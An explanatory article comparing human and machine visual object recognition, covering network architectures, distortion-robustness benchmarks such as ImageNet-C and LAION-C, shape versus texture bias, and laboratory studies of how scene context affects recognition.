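# Human and machine object recognition, and what their differences mean for perception benchmarks

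## How people and machines recognise objects

Visual object recognition is the ability to identify what is in a scene or picture, such as a dog, a kettle or a particular neighbour. People do this all day with no sense of effort. Computer programs that learn from labelled photographs now do it too, and some passed the human score on ImageNet, the field's best-known test, years ago. Researchers give people and programs the same tests, both to build better machines and to learn how human vision works. People also cite the scores as evidence of how close machines have come to perceiving the world in general, a much broader claim than what the scores measure, which is performance on a set of photographs.

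### Why recognition is hard

A mug on a desk casts one pattern of light on the retina when seen from the chair and another when seen from the doorway. The pattern also changes when someone turns the mug or switches on a lamp. A single object can cast infinitely many different images on the eye because its position, pose, lighting and background can all vary (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008, *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*). Some objects, such as cats, also change shape, and a category such as "chair" includes things with almost no parts in common.

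Different scenes can also produce the same image, because a flat image does not preserve depth. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) note in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image on the retina. An ellipse may be a round plate seen at a slant or an oval dish seen from above. A toy car close by can cover the same patch of retina as a real one down the road. The viewer cannot tell which it is from the outline alone and has to use other information, such as the surroundings or knowledge of what the world usually contains.

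The difficulty of object recognition depends less on the number of categories than on how much each object's appearance varies. Pinto and colleagues argued that telling cars from planes is hard if both can appear at any angle, size and position, while a test with a hundred categories can be easier than it looks if photographers have framed every object in the usual way. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) illustrates this with an imaginary world in which each object always produces the same pattern on the retina. Recognition there would only require looking up the pattern in a list, which machines already do far better than people.

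DiCarlo and colleagues narrow the problem to a part that experiments can handle, **core object recognition**. This is the ability to name an object or its category after seeing it for less than 200 milliseconds, despite changes in position, size, pose, lighting and background, and without any advance hint of what will appear or where. People rest their gaze on one spot for 200 to 500 milliseconds before moving to the next, so core recognition is roughly what a person gets from one glance at the middle of the visual field. The definition excludes searching a cluttered room and puzzling over a strange object for half a minute.

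Their account of how the brain might manage this is geometric. The responses of all the light-sensitive cells in the eye to an image form a list of numbers, which marks one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are cells. All the images of one car, from every angle and distance, form a curved surface in that space, and all the images of one dog form another. At the retina these surfaces are crumpled together like sheets of paper squeezed into a ball, and no flat boundary can separate them. The visual areas of the brain then transform the responses in stages until the surfaces are flatter and further apart. A simple rule can then identify the car by multiplying each cell's response by a weight, adding up the results and checking whether the total passes a threshold. The stages put the information already present about the object into a form that this rule can use, without adding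 any.

### How a model turns an image into an answer

Machine vision also re-describes the image in many stages and ends with a weighted sum. A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A **convolutional network** scans this grid with small filters, which are blocks of weights, say three pixels by three. The network lays a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, and repeats this across the image. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern, perhaps a vertical edge, occurs. Each layer has many filters and so produces many maps, which the next layer's filters scan instead of the pixels. Between some layers, a step called pooling keeps only the largest value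 in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes a pattern's exact position matter less. Filters in late layers therefore respond to patterns that are built from simpler ones layer by layer and spread over large parts of the image.

The last layers turn all this into one score for each possible label. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the values are positive and add up to 1. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability. The network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) had five convolutional layers, 60 million adjustable weights and 1,000 possible labels.

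Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. Krizhevsky and colleagues used 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, each with one of the 1,000 labels. For each batch of photographs, the computer checks how much probability the network gave to the correct labels, uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight would increase that probability, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. After many passes through the collection, the filters pick out whatever features helped to separate the labels. Nobody specifies these features, so they could be the outline of a dog, the texture of its fur or the lawn behind it.

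The **vision transformer**, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, does without filters that slide across the image. It cuts the picture into square patches. An image of H by W pixels and patches P pixels wide give N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The rest goes as follows:

1. The model flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix. Each patch becomes a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest version.
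2. It adds a learned vector for the patch's position, because the later steps would otherwise have no record of where each patch came from. It also puts one extra vector, which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence.
3. In each of 12 or more layers, a step called self-attention compares every vector with every other. The comparisons yield weights, and each vector takes up a weighted mix of what the others contain. A small network then processes each vector on its own.
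4. After the last layer, the extra vector has gathered material from the whole image, and a final layer turns it into label scores.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the vision transformer on labelled images, much as others train convolutional networks, but its design has fewer built-in assumptions. Designers of convolutional networks build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it occurs. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples, including which patches lie next to each other. To find out how far data could make up for the missing assumptions, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million images. They then replaced the last layer and trained the model briefly on the labels of another test, a step called fine-tuning.

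A model with a fixed list of labels cannot give an answer outside that list. Training on images with captions loosens this restriction. OpenAI's CLIP has an image network and a text network that produce vectors that can be compared with each other. Training on 400 million images moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions. To classify an image, the experimenter writes the candidate labels as short phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", and the answer is the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular list. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) uses this method to test CoCa, another model that learned from images and text together.

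A **vision-language model** answers in text. In a common design, an image network, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small connecting layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model takes the picture and the question as one sequence and produces the answer one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the picture, the question and the answer so far. Developers often train the image network and the language model separately, join them by training on captioned images, and then train the combined model on questions about pictures with suitable answers. Others train on images and text together from the start. Free-text answers slightly complicate testing, because the experimenter has to either list the permitted answers in the question or decide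 afterwards whether "spaniel" counts as "dog".

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A test image is in-distribution if it resembles a model's training images and **out-of-distribution** if it differs from them in kind. For *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn pure black or pure white. New photographs with the same noise are in-distribution for that network. Photographs with uniform noise, in which every pixel becomes lighter or darker by a random amount, are out-of-distribution, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

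Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. A noisy photograph is out-of-distribution for a network that learned only from clean ImageNet pictures. Collections gathered from the web already contain noisy and blurred images, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such distortions no longer count as out-of-distribution for models trained on these collections. Outsiders often can't check what a proprietary collection contains, and Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) concede in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that the boundary is blurry for models trained on large collections of this kind. People have no training set to inspect at all. They have seen rain, snow and dusk, but presumably few have seen a world in which a third of the pixels have turned black or white.

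### One laboratory trial

Many comparisons between people and models build on the procedure that Geirhos, Temme and colleagues used. The participant sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest, 123 centimetres from the screen, and looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds. A photograph about six and a half centimetres wide then appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, the mask, in the same spot for another 200. Next, sixteen icons appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the participant clicks on the one for the object's category: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. Participants guess when unsure and may change their answer until time runs out. A missing click counts as an error. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds, and a typical experiment has 1,280 trials. Random guessing would get 6.25% right.

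The mask is meant to make the comparison between people and networks fairer. The networks in that study processed each image in a single pass from input to output. The brain also has connections that run from later stages back to earlier ones, and given time it can use them to revise a first impression. Showing a picture briefly and then a mask limits this revision, though it probably does not prevent it entirely. The human score therefore reflects a single glance, and Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

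The choice of categories deals with a different mismatch, between the names people use for objects and ImageNet's labels. Someone who sees a German shepherd will normally call it a dog, and psychologists call such first-choice names entry-level categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred labels for dog breeds, which few participants could use. The experimenters therefore translated the model's labels into the human categories with WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. According to Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels fall under one of the 16 categories. The experimenters discarded the model's probabilities for the rest.

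Even the arithmetic used in this translation can change the model's answer. Suppose "dog" covers 100 labels and the model gives each a probability of 0.005, while "elephant" covers two labels with 0.2 each. Adding the probabilities gives 0.5 for dog and 0.4 for elephant, so the answer is "dog". Averaging them gives 0.005 for dog and 0.2 for elephant, so the answer is "elephant". The 2018 study added the probabilities, while the 2021 study averaged them. There is a good reason to average. A model trained on about equally many pictures per label has been trained on far more pictures of dogs than of elephants, and the sum reflects that imbalance. Dividing by the number of labels removes it, which suits an experiment that shows all 16 categories equally often.

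Other laboratories use different procedures. Huber and colleagues tested children from the age of four, showing each picture for 300 milliseconds and letting the child point to a printed sheet with no time limit. Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds of viewing and used a partly different set of 16 categories. A human score of 80% would therefore mean different things in these two studies, even on identical pictures.

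### Three separate questions

People could be better than machines at recognising objects by being more accurate, by needing less experience to become accurate, or by using better information in the picture. Evidence for one of these advantages is not evidence for the others.

Accuracy is the share of pictures that an observer names correctly, and a trial like the one above measures it directly. Experience is harder to compare because developers can count a model's training images, but a child's visual experience doesn't divide naturally into images, so researchers have to estimate how many a few years of looking amount to. A model could match a child's accuracy but have needed a thousand times as many pictures to do so.

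To find out what information an observer uses, experimenters need pictures in which different cues suggest different objects. For example, if a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, an observer who answers "cat" is relying on shape, and one who answers "elephant" is relying on texture. Mistakes are also informative, because two observers who each get 90% right may fail on the same tenth of the pictures or on entirely different ones.

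As of 2026, the best models match or beat people on some tests of accuracy, including many with distorted images, and do worse on others. They have usually needed far more images than people to reach this accuracy, and they often rely on different features and make mistakes on different images than people do.

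## Recognising distorted images

In 2018 people were far better than machines at recognising objects in degraded photographs. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues used the trial described above to test people and three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They tested twelve kinds of degradation, including noise, blur and low contrast. The networks did about as well as people on clean pictures, but their accuracy fell much faster than people's as nearly every kind of degradation grew stronger.

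Training networks on distorted pictures helped them little with other kinds of distortion. A network trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise beat people on new pictures with that noise, but did very badly on uniform noise, which looks similar. A high score on a distortion could therefore mean that a network copes with unfamiliar images in general, or only that its training set contained that distortion.

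In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. They took ImageNet photographs reserved for testing and added noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, and digital faults such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. ImageNet-C became the usual measure of **distortion robustness**, how well accuracy holds up as images become more distorted. It came without human scores, so researchers could use it to compare models with each other but not with people.

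By 2021, people had lost most of their lead over machines in recognising distorted images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, using 85,120 human trials. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and rotated images. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images whose shape and texture conflict. Averaged over all 17 sets, two models scored above people: a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million. CLIP scored just below people.

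The models differed in design, training method and training set, so the researchers could ask which of these had closed the gap. The size of the training set mattered most. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were more accurate than any trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Using vision transformers improved accuracy further, while training without labels made hardly any difference. To check whether CLIP owed its success to better labels, the researchers used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained an ordinary network on the new labels. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels.

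In adversarial training, developers alter the training pictures in tiny ways calculated to fool the network, so that it learns to resist such attacks. In tests by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, the more strongly networks had been trained this way, the worse they did on ordinary distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. Training a network to resist one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee that it will handle others.

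### Shape against texture

The five sets on which people kept their lead have something in common. Each takes away an object's fine surface texture or sets it against the object's shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues had built the set with conflicting cues in 2019, to find out which of the two an observer follows. A cue-conflict picture comes about like this:

1. The experimenter picks a photograph of a cat for its shape and a close-up of elephant skin for its texture, and runs both through a trained network.
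2. From the cat, a program keeps the responses of the network's filters together with their positions, which record where the contours lie.
3. From the elephant skin, it keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places. For filters *i* and *j* this is the sum of F(i,k) × F(j,k) over all positions *k*, where F(i,k) is the response of filter *i* at position *k*. Adding over positions preserves the pattern of the skin and discards its layout.
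4. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses match the cat's and its sums match the elephant's. The result is a cat's outline filled with grey, wrinkled skin.
5. The observer assigns the picture to one of 16 categories, which include both cat and elephant.

**Shape bias** is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. The set has 1,280 pictures, but 80 are excluded because their shape and texture come from the same category. Suppose an observer answers with the shape on 600 of the remaining 1,200, with the texture on 200 and with something else on 400. Those last 400 answers don't count, so the shape bias is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75.

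Adults scored 0.96 on this test. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, scored 0.22 after training on ImageNet. Models that learned from images and text together score in between. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 0.53 to 0.74 for vision-language models of the time when they chose from a list of categories.

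The highest machine scores match the human one. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.60 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, 0.87 for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, and 0.99 for Google's image generator Imagen, which other researchers had turned into a classifier. All three models date from 2022 or 2023, so these scores don't describe the leading models of 2026. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) got a ResNet-50 to score 0.90 to 0.94 by changing how its training images looked as training progressed (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*).

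The meaning of a given score is less clear. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly recognises anything. This is also a problem in practice, because the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested averaged 20% shape answers and 30% texture answers, so the shape-bias ratio ignores about half of their answers.

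The texture is often hard for people to recognise too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name either the shape or the texture in such pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People may prefer shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

The layout of the pictures and the answer screen may also have widened the gap. The elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat, so a network has far more texture than shape to go on. When Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it normally does with training on restyled pictures. People answered by clicking on silhouette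 icons, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this may have nudged undecided participants towards the shape.

Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy is left. When they smoothed the surfaces in pictures but preserved the edges, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. They also cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up the contours of small parts. ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy on these pictures, while the 20 human participants kept 76%. A network that needed only texture should have coped with the shuffling, so ResNet-50 must have relied heavily on local contours, such as the outline of an ear. The evidence about texture is weaker, because by the team's own measure the smoothing left about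 half of the fine variation. Newer training methods raised ResNet-50 to 62% on shuffled pictures, so the weakness was not inherent in its design.

Removing local detail from pictures makes networks more like people, as expected if local detail is what separates them. When Wolff and colleagues slightly blurred the test pictures given to OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 without retraining. They think Imagen scores so high for the same reason, since it shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it. When people see a picture for only 200 milliseconds, the optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing also filter out much of the fine detail, and the blur that made OpenCLIP most like people roughly matches that filter.

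The same difference shows up in much newer models. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) merged the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another and asked people and models which object best described the result. People chose the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4 did so 42% and 44% of the time, Qwen3.5 56% and InternVL3.5 60%. Telling the models which cue to use brought none of them above 68%. The human figure depends partly on how large the pictures appeared, because people lose the fine detail first when a picture is small or far away.

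A high shape bias also doesn't mean a model can find shapes in general. Lu and colleagues tested networks on abstract shapes formed by the arrangement of things in a natural scene. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures, which scores high on shape bias, found 14% of them. An ordinary ResNet-50 found 9%, and Lu and colleagues' own network found 36%.

### Distortions that web images don't contain

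The 2021 results did not show why large training sets help. Networks might learn something more general from more pictures, or the larger collections might simply include noisy and blurred ones. Li and colleagues looked for such images in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, by searching for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression faults.

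The researchers therefore designed a new benchmark, LAION-C, with six distortions so artificial that they should hardly ever occur on the web. It contains more than 130,000 images in 16 categories, with each distortion at five strengths. They tuned the strengths so that the weakest barely affects recognition and, at the strongest, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer can only guess.

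To check that LAION-C's pictures really are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the LAION-C paper compares samples from each with LAION images, using vectors from a CLIP network. It measures the difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which is zero for two collections with the same statistics. ImageNet-C scored about 40 and LAION-C about 70. The paper also counts LAION-C's greater difficulty as evidence that it is less familiar, but this is a weaker argument, because a picture can also be hard when most of the object is hidden.

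Nineteen people each completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. They practised on other distortions first and earned a bonus for each block of trials in which they did well. The researchers also tested 58 vision models and two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. For models, it gives the highest score that Li and colleagues list for each distortion.

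| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the picture sideways and misaligns the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short, coloured vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
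| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 × 14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | Scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars over the picture | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over the picture | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models do about as well as the best people on the first three distortions. The models are far ahead on the other three, by 35 points on Luminance Checkerboard and 41 on Geometric Shapes. People still beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

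Comparing the best person with the best model somewhat favours the models. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, while the best model is the best of dozens. This could determine whether people or models score higher on Mosaic, Glitched or Vertical Lines, where the scores are close, but it can't explain gaps of 35 or 41 points. The best single model, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, against 47.0% for the average person.

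People still outperform older networks on distorted images, as they did in 2018. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, less than half the human average. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the human average. Newer vision-language models have since replaced both.

Even the best models got a third of the pictures wrong. To test whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed to identify the objects, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, where people had beaten every model, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information for a correct answer, and a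 low score reflects a failure to use it.

The fine-tuned network does not count as more robust here, because it had already seen these distortions in training. As in 2018, a network trained on a distortion can far outperform people on it. The researchers suspect that the network uses features no person would use. They ask developers not to train on LAION-C, because the benchmark would then lose its value, as ImageNet-C did.

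### From artificial distortions to unfamiliar images in general

Li and colleagues offer LAION-C as a stand-in for challenges that a model hasn't met before. The good results on it rule out the simplest explanation for the progress since 2018, that models had seen the test distortions in training. The results don't show that models can handle every kind of unfamiliar image.

Some evidence suggests that robustness to one set of distortions carries over to another. Among 40 models that had scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both tests. However, the models that do well on both are often the largest ones with the most training data, and those might do well on almost any test.

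Both tests also change only the surface appearance of a picture. Under every distortion is an ordinary ImageNet photograph of an object that a photographer chose to show, in a usual pose and place. According to Wolff and colleagues, the pictures in the 2021 comparison come from ImageNet's training set. This may have helped the models further, since many of the networks would then have learned from the undistorted originals, which the participants had never seen.

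Silhouettes are a useful check because they are also easy to make from photographs but remove different information. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) reduced objects to white shapes on black and asked 26 vision-language models to name them. On 100 ImageNet categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.6% on photographs to 17.1% on silhouettes. The average accuracy of sixteen models with freely available weights fell from 41% to 6%. These losses are large, even though the models are from a later generation than most of those in the LAION-C study.

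The results are more mixed than the universal collapse Baranwal and colleagues describe. The same 16 models scored 47.5% on photographs of a set of thin objects and 46.5% on silhouettes. On drawings of Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 49%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 27%. Answers also had to match the expected name exactly, and the silhouettes were at most 200 pixels across.

The study has no human scores for ordinary objects, so it can't show how much better people would do than models at choosing among 100 categories from an outline. People did better on silhouettes in 2021, but that test had only 16 categories. The silhouette results do show that a model can be very accurate on photographs and still lose most of that accuracy when colour, texture and background are removed together. Success on LAION-C is good evidence that a model can recognise objects despite new kinds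 of visual clutter and interference. Measuring how well it handles unusual poses, unusual places or missing surfaces requires tests that vary those things.

### Higher scores and less human-like vision

For years, people had the best scores on distorted images, so it made sense to treat a model's better score as a step towards human vision. Li and colleagues think further gains now point to "super-human (in other words, less human-like) vision models" instead.

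In LAION-C's Stickers distortion, patches cover about 92% of the object at the strongest level, and people can make out almost nothing. Some vision transformers can still identify the object, probably from bits of background visible between the patches, although the researchers didn't test this directly. The models also make different mistakes from people. Error consistency measures how much two observers' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between models and people, it ranged from about 0 to 0.4 on LAION-C. Older models scored in the same range on older tests, so large gains in accuracy have not made models' mistakes more like people's.

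Some of the difference between models' mistakes and people's is unavoidable, because a model that names every picture correctly makes none. For the 17 sets of images from 2021, Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest error consistency any model could reach with the human participants is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a model that is much more accurate than people must have low error consistency with them, whatever features it uses.

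The limit explains only part of the difference, because real models fall well short of it. OpenCLIP was 78% accurate on those images, and its error consistency with people was 0.28, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. The slight blur that raised its shape bias also lowered its accuracy to 72%, the same as the human average, and raised its error consistency with people to 0.37.

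## How people use the surrounding scene

On LAION-C's Stickers pictures, some models probably identified hidden objects from the parts of the background still visible. People use backgrounds too. Someone who sees a blurred yellow shape in a fruit bowl will take it for a banana or a lemon, but the same shape on a grey screen could be almost anything. An object's **scene context** is everything else in the image. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied its effect using **incongruent objects**, which appear in scenes where people wouldn't expect them.

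### Objects in the wrong place

In 1975 Stephen Palmer showed 64 students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, for three seconds, and then briefly showed them a single object to name. According to a teaching sheet from ShortCutsTV (2017), the students correctly named 83% of objects that suited the scene, such as a loaf of bread after a kitchen. They named 63% when they had seen no scene, and an unsuitable scene lowered that to 49%. Accuracy was lowest, at 40%, when an object didn't belong in the scene but looked like something that did, such as an American mailbox shown after a kitchen, since the mailbox is shaped rather like a loaf.

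Palmer's students had time to think about the kitchen before the object appeared. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested whether a scene still matters when people see it together with the object, and only for a single glance. They made drawings in which an object could break any of five rules. A fire hydrant could break them like this:

- **Support:** it floats in the air.
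- **Interposition:** the building behind it shows through.
- **Probability:** it stands in a kitchen.
- **Position:** it stands on top of a mailbox in a street.
- **Size:** it is larger than a building.

Each of 96 students read the name of an object, saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a mask with a dot on one spot. They then said whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9% of the objects that obeyed the rules and 45.0% of those that broke them. Detection got worse with each broken rule. The usual measure, d′, is 0 when people can't tell whether an object is present and rises as they get better at it. It fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three rules. Interposition was the only rule that made no difference when broken alone.

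A hydrant on a mailbox was at least as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen, so people must take in some of a scene's arrangement at a glance, as well as the kind of place it is. An incongruent object didn't affect the detection of normal objects around it. For example, a hydrant on the pavement was no harder to detect when a sofa floated above the street. People could therefore still make sense of the street despite the sofa, and this made the sofa itself harder to detect.

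### Seeing or guessing

Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson objected in 1998 that the participants in Biederman and colleagues' experiments might have been guessing. Someone who has just seen a living room will tend to say yes when asked about a sofa, whether or not they saw one. Researchers correct for this by counting how often people say yes to an object that wasn't there. Biederman and colleagues had averaged these false alarms over likely and unlikely objects, which made people look better at detecting likely objects than they were. When Hollingworth and Henderson counted false alarms separately for likely and unlikely objects, the advantage of a fitting scene disappeared. There was also no advantage when people had to choose between two objects that suited the scene equally well or equally badly. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects independently of the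 scene.

Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter replied in 2004 with experiments that Davenport (2005) describes in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs and then swapped the objects in pairs, so that a zebra stood in a living room and a sofa on an African plain. Twelve participants saw each photograph for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and typed the name of the object without any suggested names. No object or background appeared twice. Participants named 82% of the objects in fitting scenes and 68% of those in scenes that didn't fit. They made mistakes like typing "sofa" for the zebra in the living room once in 168 trials, but would have made them often if they had been guessing from the background alone. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) found the same advantage for fitting backgrounds.

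Objects also helped people to recognise backgrounds. When asked to name the place, participants named 70% of the backgrounds that had a fitting object in front and 54% of those with one that did not fit. In later experiments by Davenport, people named objects more accurately when they appeared next to a related object, whether or not the background suited them. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, also found that people recognise objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects are in their proper positions relative to each other.

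However, the participants did best, at 91%, when the object had no background, perhaps because its outline was easy to see. In this experiment, a fitting scene only did less harm than a wrong one. Palmer's results are better evidence that a scene can help.

The near absence of mistakes like "sofa" rules out blind guessing, but people may still have made informed guesses. A participant who glimpsed stripes and a dry plain could have typed "zebra" without seeing the animal clearly. The scene may have changed what participants saw, or only which word they chose. This distinction doesn't affect accuracy, since combining a vague impression with knowledge of the surroundings is a good way to identify things.

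### Weighing the object against the scene

Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two. Call the candidate object *o*, the evidence from the object's own appearance *e*, and the scene context *c*. Then

P(*o* | *e*, *c*) ∝ P(*e* | *o*) × P(*o* | *c*)

The left side is the probability that the object is *o*, given its appearance and the scene. On the right, P(*e* | *o*) is how likely such an object is to look like this, and P(*o* | *c*) is how likely the object is to be *o* in such a scene. ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each candidate's product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives the actual probabilities.

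The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if we assume that P(*e* | *o*, *c*) = P(*e* | *o*). This means that once we know what the object is, the scene gives no further information about how it looks. The assumption is only approximately true, because dusk darkens a hydrant along with the rest of the street, and a crowded shelf hides parts of the objects on it.

Suppose someone glances at a kitchen worktop and sees a rounded, oblong object that could be a loaf or a mailbox. It looks a little metallic, which is 20 times as likely for a mailbox as for a loaf. But loaves are 100 times as common as mailboxes on kitchen worktops. The odds of mailbox to loaf are therefore 20 × 1/100 = 1/5, which gives the loaf a probability of about 83%. "Loaf" is the best available answer, even though it is wrong if the object is really a mailbox.

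A closer look reveals a hinge and a small red flag. The appearance is now 2,000 times as likely for a mailbox as for a loaf. The scene still makes a loaf 100 times as likely as a mailbox, so the combined odds are 2,000 × 1/100, or 20 to 1 in favour of the mailbox, a probability of about 95%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same scene can determine the answer when the object is hard to see and hardly matter when it is clear, and why a longer look can correct a mistake that came from the scene.

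The rule treats the scene as known, but Davenport and Potter's results on backgrounds contradict this. People who get only a glimpse have to work out both the place and the object. If *s* is the evidence from the background, the rule becomes P(*o*, *c* | *e*, *s*) ∝ P(*e* | *o*) × P(*s* | *c*) × P(*o*, *c*), where P(*o*, *c*) is how often the object and the place occur together. A clear view of either a zebra or a savanna then makes the other more probable.

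### How much of the scene people need

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) measured which properties of a scene help people recognize objects in *Putting visual object recognition in context*. They ran ten online experiments, each with 80 participants, using 2,259 photographs of objects from 55 categories. A box first showed participants where the object would appear, so they didn't have to search for it. In most of the experiments, they then saw the photograph for 200 milliseconds and typed one word to name the object. An answer was correct if it matched one given by other people who had unlimited time to view the whole photograph.

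The scene helped more when the object was smaller. The objects covered about 1 to 8 degrees of the visual field (1 degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). When participants saw only the small rectangle containing the object, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. The probability rule predicts this pattern if a small object provides little evidence of its own. Zhang and colleagues also varied the visible surroundings from nothing to 128 times the object's area, and accuracy depended on how much was visible.

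In photographs of 1,024 × 1,280 pixels, blurring the surroundings with a filter up to 8 pixels wide did not measurably reduce their benefit, but a 32-pixel filter eliminated it. For all but the smallest objects in this test, blurring the object impaired recognition more than blurring everything around it, although the object covered far fewer pixels.

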